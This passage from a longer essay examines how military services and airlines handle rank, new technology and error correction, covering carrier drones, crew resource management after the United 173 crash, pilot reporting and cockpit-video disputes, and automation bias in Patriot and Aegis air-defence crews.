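The Navy had an early chance to buy the Predator's ancestor. In June 1988 a DARPA drone called Amber flew for almost 40 hours. The Navy's ships carried missiles that could fly farther than the ships could see, and Amber could have found targets for them. Ehrhard reports that the officers who commanded surface ships never made a strong case for it. Congress had also frozen drone budgets, and the project ended. Amber's designer kept improving it for foreign buyers, and it became the Gnat 750 and then the Predator.

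The Navy later tested an experimental jet, the X-47B, which took off from an aircraft carrier in May 2013, landed on one that July, and refuelled in flight in 2015. These tests supported a planned drone called UCLASS, which would fly from carriers to gather intelligence and attack targets. The Navy's leaders favoured a long-endurance, lightly armed patrol aircraft, while some members of Congress, including Senator John McCain, wanted a stealthy bomber that could get past strong air defences.

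In February 2016 the Pentagon chose neither option and instead turned the project into a drone that refuels other aircraft, now called the MQ-25 Stingray. Boeing won an $805 million contract in 2018 to build the first four. The Navy wanted the MQ-25 to deliver about 15,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the carrier. In June 2021 a Boeing test aircraft refuelled a crewed fighter.

This appears to be a clear case of redirection. Engineers had shown that a jet drone could operate from a carrier, but the Navy gave its first such aircraft a support job, refueling other planes, and left attack missions to pilots. The budget that ended the strike drone also increased planned purchases of crewed F/A-18 and F-35 fighters. A tanker posed little threat to naval aviators whose careers depended on flying strike missions.

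But the Navy badly needed a tanker. It had retired its dedicated carrier tankers, and its F/A-18 Super Hornets were spending 20 to 30 per cent of their missions refuelling one another. A tanker drone could free those fighters for combat and extend their range, which mattered because the Navy had to plan for operating carriers further from the coast to counter the threat of Chinese missiles. A tanker was also simpler than a stealth bomber. The X-47B was only a demonstrator, without weapons or combat sensors, so an operational strike drone would have needed years of expensive work.

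Robert Work's role does not fit the cultural explanation neatly either. He had argued for long-range strike drones on carriers before becoming deputy defense secretary, but in that office he helped lead the review that produced the tanker. Grant finds that the services adopt drones that solve a recognised military problem and have steady funding, which fits the MQ-25 well. The tanker had an obvious purpose, while the Navy and Congress never agreed on what UCLASS was for.

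Aviators' preferences probably made the MQ-25 tanker easier to accept, but cost and need could have led to the same decision without those preferences. By 2025, with the MQ-25 under way, the Navy was paying several companies for early designs of armed drones that would fly from carriers alongside its fighters. If identity were the main obstacle, the Navy should have kept avoiding armed drones.

### Who commands the collaborative combat aircraft

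The Air Force is further along with the same idea. Its collaborative combat aircraft are jet drones that carry missiles and accompany crewed fighters. In April 2024 the service chose General Atomics and Anduril, a newer defence company, to build the first prototypes, and both designs flew in 2025. It planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026.

Software flies these drones, and a person assigns them tasks such as searching an area or attacking a target. In the Air Force's main concept, that person is a fighter pilot in a nearby aircraft. The service chose the F-22 as the first fighter to work with the drones, and in an October 2025 test over Nevada, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct another General Atomics drone.

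This arrangement protects the fighter pilot's jurisdiction because the pilot gives up some of the flying but gains command of several aircraft. It is still a real change for the Air Force. In War Room, Kinney and Rayman cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre's complaint that the service's culture resisted letting one person control several aircraft.

Putting the controller nearby makes technical sense because an enemy such as China would try to jam satellite links, and a short-range link between aircraft is harder to disrupt. Vulnerability to jamming also counted against the BGM-34C in the 1970s. But the controller need not be a fighter pilot. Air battle managers, officers who direct fighters from radar aircraft or ground stations, already do similar work. If they perform as well as fighter pilots in trials and the Air Force still reserves the job for pilots, identity will be a more likely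 reason than technical need.

The drones will also need fewer people than the Reaper. The Air Force expects to keep most of the aircraft ready without flying them every day, because software does not need regular practice. It has picked Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for the first operational unit.

### What the services changed after Ukraine

Collaborative combat aircraft are cheap only compared with fighters. Frank Kendall, as Air Force secretary, aimed for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, or very roughly $25 million. For that money the Pentagon could buy about 700 LUCAS drones, which fly into their targets and cost about $35,000 each. A LUCAS cannot do the same job, since it cannot escort a fighter or shoot down a jet. But the fighting in Ukraine showed how quickly a large war uses up drones, and the United States had bought few that were cheap enough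 to lose in large numbers.

The Army changed its plans most visibly. In February 2024 it cancelled a new crewed scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it, and its chief of staff, General Randy George, cited lessons from Ukraine. It also began retiring the Shadow drone, and in 2025 it decided to stop buying the Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. Pilots have less influence in the Army than in the Air Force, which may have made the helicopter easier to give up. Cheap drones in Ukraine were also destroying the kinds of vehicles and artillery the Army uses, which gave it a direct reason to change.

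Much of the pressure on the services came from civilian leaders. In August 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, promised to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years, but the programme had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. That December the Pentagon announced a $1 billion plan to buy small attack drones in four rounds. The first round, in 2026, was for about 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, and the last was for 150,000 at less than half that price.

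According to Ehrhard's history, the Pentagon took control of drone development away from the services in 1993 and gave it to a central office. When the office closed five years later, it had helped bring only one drone into service, and the Air Force still had to spend heavily to make that drone, the Predator, reliable. Ehrhard concluded that a new weapon needs supporters among the people who will use it. Small drones may attract such supporters more easily than the Predator did, because an infantry soldier can learn to fly one without becoming a pilot.

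## How airlines changed their culture to catch errors

Rank affects what an organisation buys and also whether a junior person corrects a senior one. The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing between members of a crew. When it is steep, a co-pilot may see the captain's mistake and keep quiet, or mention it so mildly that the captain misses the point. Missile crews face the same problem, but it is better documented in airlines because cockpit voice recorders preserve what junior pilots said before a crash.

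### What the crew of United 173 said about their fuel

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, with the first officer flying. When the landing gear came down, the crew heard a thump, and the lights to confirm the main wheels were locked did not come on. They circled at 5,000 feet to deal with the problem. They had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and were burning 220 pounds a minute, so they could stay up for about an hour.

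The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), that the crew had done every necessary check on the landing gear about 30 minutes before the crash and could have landed then. The captain agreed with the airline on a landing time of about 18:05, but he did not want to hurry the flight attendants, who were preparing the passengers. AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints the report and gives the times of the conversations that followed.

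| Time | Fuel left | What the junior crew said | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:46–17:49 | 5,000 lb | The first officer asked the flight engineer, then the captain, how much fuel they had | Answered "Five" |
| 17:50 | About 5,000 lb | The first officer queried waiting another 15 minutes, and the engineer warned that it would "run us low on fuel" | Had the engineer tell the airline that they would land with 4,000 lb |
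| 17:56–17:57 | 4,000 lb | The first officer asked about the fuel again | Sent the engineer to see how the cabin was getting on |
| 18:02 | 3,000 lb | The engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it" | Told him what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing |
| 18:06 | One engine failing | The first officer said that they were losing an engine | Asked why |

At 18:01 the DC-8 was about five nautical miles from the airport. A controller gave the crew a heading away from it, the first officer accepted, and nobody suggested turning back. By the time the first engine failed, they were more than 17 miles out. The first officer did not say they should land until two minutes later. The other engines stopped one by one, and the plane crashed in a suburb six miles short of the airport, killing eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer.

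All three men knew roughly how much fuel they had, but none of them said how many minutes it would last. Another 15 minutes would use 3,300 of the 5,000 pounds, leaving about 1,700 at landing, less than half of what the captain had told the airline to expect. The engineer came closest to correcting the captain, but still used the captain's assumption to calculate the landing figures.

United's manual already told crew members to speak up when they noticed a departure from safe practice. The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain, who had been preoccupied with the landing gear. It added that a captain's stature and management style may subtly pressure the rest of the crew to conform to his thinking.

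It is less certain that deference kept the other crew members quiet. The NTSB listed as a possible contributing factor that they either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or did not get their concern across, without deciding which. According to a sidebar in AVweb's reprint, the first officer knew the fuel was low but failed to say so convincingly. The recording is consistent with that account, but also with all three people being so absorbed in one problem that nobody worked out how long the fuel would last.

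The DC-8 carried a third crew member, a position ALPA was then fighting to keep on other jets. He gave the clearest warning before the engines failed, which supports the union's claim that a third person notices problems, but his warning did not prevent the failure.

### The NTSB's study of 37 accidents

One accident cannot show how common this is. For *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB re-examined its files on 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990, including Portland, in which it had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.

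Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so the captain flies about half the time. But the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. This is partly because captains normally do the taxiing and often take the controls in bad weather, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might have put the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, a count of 13 or more would occur by chance about once in 270 tries.

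The NTSB still declined to draw a conclusion from the imbalance, which has at least two possible explanations. When the captain flies, the junior pilot has to monitor the senior one, and a steep authority gradient does most harm in that arrangement. Flying also takes up attention. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the aircraft themselves. Rank and workload would each produce the same imbalance, and both may contribute.

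The figures on monitoring are more direct evidence about the junior pilot's role. The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. Of these, 70 were failures to notice or challenge somebody else's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the accidents. First officers made 54 of these 70 errors. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had judged the original mistake to be a cause of the crash.

The mistake that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to act, such as not abandoning an approach that had become unstable. Correcting this is more awkward than pointing out a switch in the wrong position, because the first officer is questioning the captain's judgement rather than identifying a plain error. There is also no obvious moment to speak, and the captain may be about to abandon the approach anyway.

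Crew members probably found it harder to speak up when they were new to the job or to each other. More than half the first officers were in their first year in the job. Of the 15 crews for which the NTSB had the information, 11 were on their first day together. Based on figures from two airlines, the expected share was about 7 per cent at one and 30 per cent at the other.

The study's records did not show whether a silent pilot had missed the error or had seen it and said nothing, and those problems need different remedies. Accident files also leave out flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain listened, so they cannot be used to measure how often monitoring works.

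### Crew resource management

After the Portland crash, in June 1979, the NTSB asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach captains "participative management" and everyone else in the cockpit to be assertive. NASA and the industry held a workshop on the subject in San Francisco that month. This led to crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them while the captain keeps the final decision. United adopted CRM in 1981, according to John's *Lessons from 1978 Portland plane crash are still saving lives today*, and the FAA had made it compulsory by the mid-1990s.

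The training starts in a classroom, with lectures, group exercises and videos. Captains learn to delegate tasks during an emergency and to ask for opinions before they decide. Junior pilots learn to ask questions, to argue for the course of action they think best, and to persist if the captain dismisses them. With this training, the engineer at Portland might have said that 5,000 pounds of fuel would last 22 minutes and that they needed to turn towards the airport now.

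Next, a full crew flies a realistic trip in a simulator, where things go wrong, and then watches parts of it on video with an instructor. Nobody passes or fails. After that, the airline has to reinforce the habits, which depends on its instructors, its managers and the senior pilots who check other pilots' work, because new first officers will notice if these people treat the course as a formality.

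The NTSB suggested telling the flying pilot to make a mistake on purpose during the simulator sessions. A good captain may otherwise fly the whole exercise without one, which leaves the first officer nothing to challenge. The NTSB acknowledged that pilots might carry a bad habit back to real flights, but thought the practice was worth the risk.

Some captains disliked the early courses. Robert Helmreich, a University of Texas psychologist who studied CRM, recalled with two colleagues in 1999 that pilots had called it "charm school" and an attempt to manipulate their personalities. Their criticism was partly fair, because the first courses borrowed heavily from corporate management seminars and included games that had little to do with flying. Later versions covered briefings, workload and in-flight decisions, and most pilots came to accept them, but a small minority thought less of teamwork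 after the training than before it. Captains also lost some of the deference that went with the job.

There is fairly good evidence that CRM changes what crews do. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that pilots generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards. But the FAA warns, in guidance quoted by the NTSB, that attitudes tend to slip back to their old level without refresher training.

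Salas and colleagues could not tell whether crew resource management (CRM) training had made flying safer. Passenger deaths per million boardings on US airlines fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. But aircraft, warning systems and simulators were also improving, and few airlines offered CRM in the early 1980s. Even in 1993, three of eight large airlines in an ALPA survey gave newly promoted first officers no full-crew simulator practice of this kind. GAO's *Human Factors* reports that pilots' performance played a part in about 30 per cent of the major-airline accidents that the NTSB investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995. That share is a rough limit on what the training could achieve, because cockpit training can do little about the other accidents.

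The crew of United 232 showed the behaviour that crew resource management (CRM) training aims for. In July 1989 an engine on their DC-10 broke apart and destroyed the hydraulic systems, which left the aircraft almost uncontrollable. The captain brought in another captain who was travelling as a passenger, and together they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. More than 100 people died in the crash landing, but almost 200 survived. People often cite the flight as proof that CRM saves lives, though nobody can know what the same crew would have done without the training.

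### Reports in exchange for protection

CRM helps a crew catch its own errors, but it does not bring them to anyone else's attention. A pilot who admits an error to an airline or a regulator may lose a job or a licence. Three kinds of programme address this by offering pilots something in return for information about errors.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. A pilot describes what happened, and NASA's analysts remove anything that would identify the people involved. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the fine or suspension, provided that the pilot acted inadvertently, filed the report within ten days and has had no recent violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

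The 1981 task force on crew size supported confidential reporting, although it found the reports a poor basis for counting errors. They are more useful for showing how errors happen. Dismukes, who worked on a NASA project about distraction, used 107 of these reports to study crews who had neglected one task while busy with another. This kind of neglect occurred at Portland and played a part in nearly half of the crew-error accidents his project reviewed.

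In the 1990s US airlines began adding their own reporting programmes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reads every report. If all three accept it, the pilot may have to retrain but faces no punishment from the airline or the FAA. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate disregard for safety. Because the analysts know which airline and route a report concerns, they can fix local problems that they could only suspect from NASA's anonymous reports.

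Flight-data monitoring can catch errors that nobody reports. The airline routinely copies data from the aircraft's recorders, and software flags moments when a flight went outside set limits, such as descending too fast close to the ground. Fifty such events at the same airport may mean that the approach procedure is bad, even though a single one may mean little. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) counted at least 25 or so airlines outside the United States that already did this. American carriers were slower, partly because pilots and airlines feared how the FAA, employers and courts would use the data. In 2001 the FAA adopted a rule that barred it from using data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

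Unions also gained control over who may contact the pilot. The airline's safety analysts normally see the data without names. Only a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot from the union, can link an event to a particular crew. The gatekeeper calls the crew, asks what happened and passes on the explanation without saying who gave it.

Supporters argue that this arrangement produces information nobody would otherwise have. The data show that an aircraft came in too fast, but only the pilot can say that a controller had asked for a late descent. However, a manager may not learn that one pilot keeps making the same mistake, and the gatekeeper who does know belongs to an organisation whose purpose is to defend that pilot. Gatekeepers can press a pilot to retrain, but outsiders cannot easily check how often they do.

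Through these agreements, pilots have improved the oversight of their profession while limiting what their overseers can see. They have also been willing to leave such agreements. The reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 when the company and its pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline. Pilots therefore seem to need some protection before they will file reports, though nobody has measured how much.

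### The dispute over cockpit video

Unions have so far rejected cameras on all terms offered. The Air Current traces the dispute to EgyptAir 990, a Boeing 767 that dived into the Atlantic in October 1999 with 217 people on board. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but Egypt's aviation authority rejected that conclusion. The plane's recorders had captured voices and control movements, but no video of who moved the controls. In April 2000 the NTSB recommended that all airliners already carrying voice and data recorders also carry a crash-proof video recorder by 2005.

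At an NTSB hearing in 2004, ALPA argued that flight data are more objective than pictures, and that a vivid image could lead investigators to stop looking once they had someone to blame. It also feared that recordings would be misused, as some had been before. After a Delta crash in 1988, television news played recordings of the crew chatting when they should have been working. Congress then stopped the media from obtaining recordings of domestic accidents, but in 2000 an American network broadcast one from a crash in Colombia. Prosecutors and employers could also use recordings against pilots, except where a union contract prevented it.

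Frank Hilldrup, an NTSB investigator, told the same hearing that the technology existed and the costs were low, as HeraldNet's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras* reported. The NTSB has since argued in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* that video would have helped it understand what crews did in recent crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Helicopters provide the best test of ALPA's worry about hasty blame. For decades investigators could not establish why some Robinson helicopters broke up in flight, and people disagreed over whether to blame the pilots or the design. In June 2025 Australian investigators published the first inquiry into such an accident with cockpit video. They found that both the pilot's actions and the helicopter's design had contributed, and Robinson is revising its guidance to pilots. The video led to a fuller explanation in that case, but one investigation does not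 show that video always will.

Robinson and Airbus Helicopters began fitting cameras without any legal requirement, and The Air Current notes that many pilots of small aircraft have no union to object. This doesn't prove that unions are the reason airliners lack cameras, because small helicopters often have no other recorder, so a camera adds much more there than in a jet that already records its controls and its crew's voices. The FAA also refused, evidently without union pressure, to require recorders in small aircraft because they could cost the industry up to $180 million.

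For some 15 years, the FAA repeated in letters that it had seen no compelling evidence for cameras on large aircraft. It did not mention privacy in those letters until 2020. The unions' influence is easier to see in Congress. In June 2023, a House bill would have required airliners to carry voice and video recorders able to store 25 hours. The video requirement was gone by July, and The Air Current credits the unions with blocking it.

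ALPA's fear of leaks is based on past events, but its claim that video would not improve safety is weaker. Investigators who have used video found it valuable, and the union itself asks for the money to be spent on equipment that helps pilots instead. Its opposition to video is also in some tension with its campaign to keep two pilots in the cockpit, since video of ordinary flights would be among the best ways to show how often the second pilot catches a mistake.

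The crash of Air India 171 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, revived the argument over cockpit cameras. Shortly after take-off, the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cut-off position. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. A camera would probably have shown whether anyone moved the switches, and who, but not why. Without one, investigators have relied partly on indirect evidence, including what CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) calls a psychological autopsy.

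Secrecy intended to protect pilots can also leave them under suspicion for longer. In July 2026 the investigators of the AI-171 crash told India's Supreme Court that they would not release the recordings or a transcript, and expected a draft of the final report in October. Victims' families were already suspicious because the preliminary report had described part of the cockpit conversation. The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims' kin seek black box data* (2026) quotes one relative asking whether that selective disclosure was meant to shift the blame onto the pilots.

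In January 2025, a US FAA committee that included unions, airlines and manufacturers accepted that cockpit video has value alongside other data, but it wanted safeguards against misuse first. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2025) delivered its final report that August. The rule the FAA issued in January 2026 covers only sound. It raises the recording time on new airliners from two hours to 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026).

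Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* reported that ALPA had also raised privacy objections to longer voice recordings, while the airlines' lobby supported them. Congress required the longer recordings anyway in a 2024 law, but it also told the FAA to protect them from unauthorised disclosure and limit who could use them. The law still allowed their use in criminal investigations, which ALPA had wanted to rule out. A similar compromise might be possible for video, giving accident investigators access to the footage but not employers or broadcasters. Crashes abroad would remain a problem, because American law cannot bind prosecutors or television stations in other countries.

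## How military crews supervise automated weapons and AI

The US Army and US Navy have taught their missile-defence crews to treat automation very differently. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them, and both can fire without a human command. Their crews may have only seconds to correct a mistake, which may come from the software, whereas an airline crew often has minutes to correct a captain's mistake.

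### Similar automation, different habits

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems mode by mode. A "track" is an object that the radar is following. To decide whether a track is friendly, crews or software use its position, speed, radio emissions and response to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
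|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Automatic identification | Three separate sets of rules, which the crew can switch on singly or together |
| Software picks out threats and the crew fires | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

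The match is not perfect, and some of the difference between the services may come from the machines. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the software's decisions. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces this to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's engineers adapted Safeguard's logic for the lower air, where a radar can mistake many more objects for a missile.

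A Patriot battery's control station normally has a junior officer, often a lieutenant, and enlisted operators. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it controls when they may fire. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify an aircraft, even when the software could do it. The captain is on board and answers for the decision to fire.

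Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, partly because crews have little time to react to a ballistic missile. Soldiers trained largely through rote drills. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army shortened the training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Under its ordinary personnel rules, it then moved them to other jobs before they became proficient.

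The Navy taught its sailors to doubt their equipment. A 1991 training manual warned that the device for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told sailors that their training would never end. Kahn and colleagues cite it as evidence that the Navy prefers human decisions. But the manual dates from three years after an Aegis crew shot down an airliner, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster. Doubting the equipment also didn't always make sailors cautious about firing. They were to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and no friendly reply came.

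The Army had once been wary of Patriot's automatic mode too. Hawley took part in early studies that found the software unreliable in ambiguous situations, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had guidance not to use the mode. In the Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

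In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. He has a professional interest in this criticism, because his field studies the problems he accuses the Army of neglecting. But he wrote the warning 11 years before the accidents, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

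### How a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F-18

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft, killing three airmen, according to Breaking Defense. In the first accident, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in the next accident:

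1. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was none, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted the batteries to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
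4. The interceptor flew towards the false track and turned on its own seeker. It found a Navy F-18.
5. Crews can abort an interceptor in flight, but nobody aborted this one, and it destroyed the aircraft.

Under the standby rule, a routine order to prepare had become the decision to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The crews below him could have asked what he meant, but the difference in authority between a headquarters and a battery may have discouraged them. Although people were in the chain of command throughout, probably none of them believed they were choosing to shoot.

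Requiring a person to approve each launch would not have fully solved the problem. Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the software's mistaken identification. This is a clear example of automation bias, because the operator could have refused but was not in the habit of doing so.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and technical failures and faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

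After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army still operated the machine, but the Air Force now made every decision to fire it. In Abbott's terms, the Army had lost part of its jurisdiction, although the machine had not changed. The new rule protected aircraft but created a serious risk, because a ballistic missile may arrive before a crew can get permission from a distant headquarters. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the Patriots, so the new rule was not tested in that war. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

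The Army also added checks before a launch, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and crew members still moved to other jobs too soon. Similar errors still appeared in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### How the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and treated it as an attacker.

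The crew was under extreme stress. Their ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*. A crew that expects an attack can easily interpret ambiguous reports as signs of one.

Accounts differ on what the crew did with the data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* suggests that they failed to recognise what Aegis was showing them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say the crew rejected it, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion, a tendency to dismiss a machine's output even when it is reliable. Clearer displays might help prevent similar errors by a crew that misses the information, but a crew that sees it and disbelieves it needs better training in when to trust the system.

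The *Vincennes* incident is a strong argument against the idea that the Army only needed to become more like the Navy. The ship's crew disregarded sound data, while Patriot crews accepted false data, and people died in both cases. The record cannot show which approach is safer overall, because two mistakes in eleven launches are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, and because Aegis ships and Patriot batteries face different threats in different surroundings.

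Some of the blame placed on culture may also belong to procurement. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents. It also cites the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on sailors who knew the older equipment. The Navy evidently bought automation that its sailors struggled to use, even though it values human judgement on its missile ships.

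Hawley also criticizes the Army for usually finalizing a weapon's requirements at the start and leaving most serious testing until development is nearly complete, when redesign is expensive. The FAA made much the same mistake with the STARS displays for air traffic controllers. Poor procurement and excessive trust can reinforce each other, because a crew that never learns how the software fails has little reason to doubt it.

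The problem extends beyond the United States. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. It identifies challenges inherent to how people and these machines interact. A simulator experiment could separate those challenges from the effects of service culture better than the accident record can. Researchers could show Army and Navy crews the same mixture of false tracks and correct but surprising ones, then count how often each group accepted the false tracks and rejected the correct ones.

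### What troops trust, and why

For *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 troops who direct air strikes from the ground, and who therefore depend on the aircraft without operating it. The survey ran between 2014 and early 2015, covered all the services, and asked whether the troops would prefer crewed aircraft or drones in various scenarios. Many had reservations about drones. Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it, but they could not find the point at which confidence becomes trust.

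Surprisingly, respondents' preferences did not differ significantly by whether they had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, or by whether they had directed an armed drone in combat. On average, drones accounted for 20 per cent of the strikes respondents had directed. Those above that average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.31).

Personal contact looked like a more promising explanation. Respondents had met the crew beforehand 12 per cent of the time for crewed aircraft and 6 per cent for drones. They had spoken to the crew by phone 30 per cent of the time for crewed aircraft and 13 per cent for drones. Among respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews, the preference for drones doubled. Even this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and testing several explanations gives a fair chance of finding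 one such pattern by luck.

The survey's respondents recruited one another, so they may not represent everyone in the job. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard argued that the survey overlooked how committed drone crews are to supporting troops. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they were studying perceptions, not performance. Human pilots flew the drones remotely, so the results concern trust in distant people as much as trust in machines. The pilots' low standing in the Air Force may also have coloured opinion.

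*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI more directly, using an aircraft-identification task with 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether its source was well tested, and whether it was correct.

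In the study, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and reliance levelled off among the best informed. This suggests that brief training courses may leave people overconfident. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

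In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
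| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Net agreement that AI has many beneficial uses | +88 | +73 |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | −7 | +27 |

Net agreement is the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated because they were enthusiastic about AI but less inclined to assume it was right. Both groups changed their answers most often when the advice came from an AI described as well tested.

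The advice was correct about half the time, so it must have contradicted people in about half the rounds, whatever their skill. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, cadets gave way in roughly 28 per cent of disagreements and the comparison group in 46 per cent. The first row of the table suggests a simpler reason for this large gap than military training. The comparison group's 52 per cent accuracy was barely better than guessing between two answers, which gave them good reason to take advice, while the cadets were good at the task and needed less help.

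The groups differed in other ways too. The public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and covers nine countries. The cadets were much more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. A cadet at a computer is also a poor stand-in for a Patriot crew near the end of a long, uneventful shift, which is when Hawley expects vigilance to fail.

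According to Kahn and colleagues, surveys of serving personnel by Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found that respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how commanders should use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but the Army also had a policy of human control in 2003. Survey answers about oversight are weak evidence of how people will act when they have 20 seconds to decide.

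### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. According to the department's summary, a weapon must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions. Certain autonomous weapons need a special review before the military can develop or field them.

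The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement in advance by deciding where a system may operate and what it may attack, as an Aegis crew does when it sets the conditions for automatic fire. There is a good case for this flexibility. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles could not approve each interception in time.

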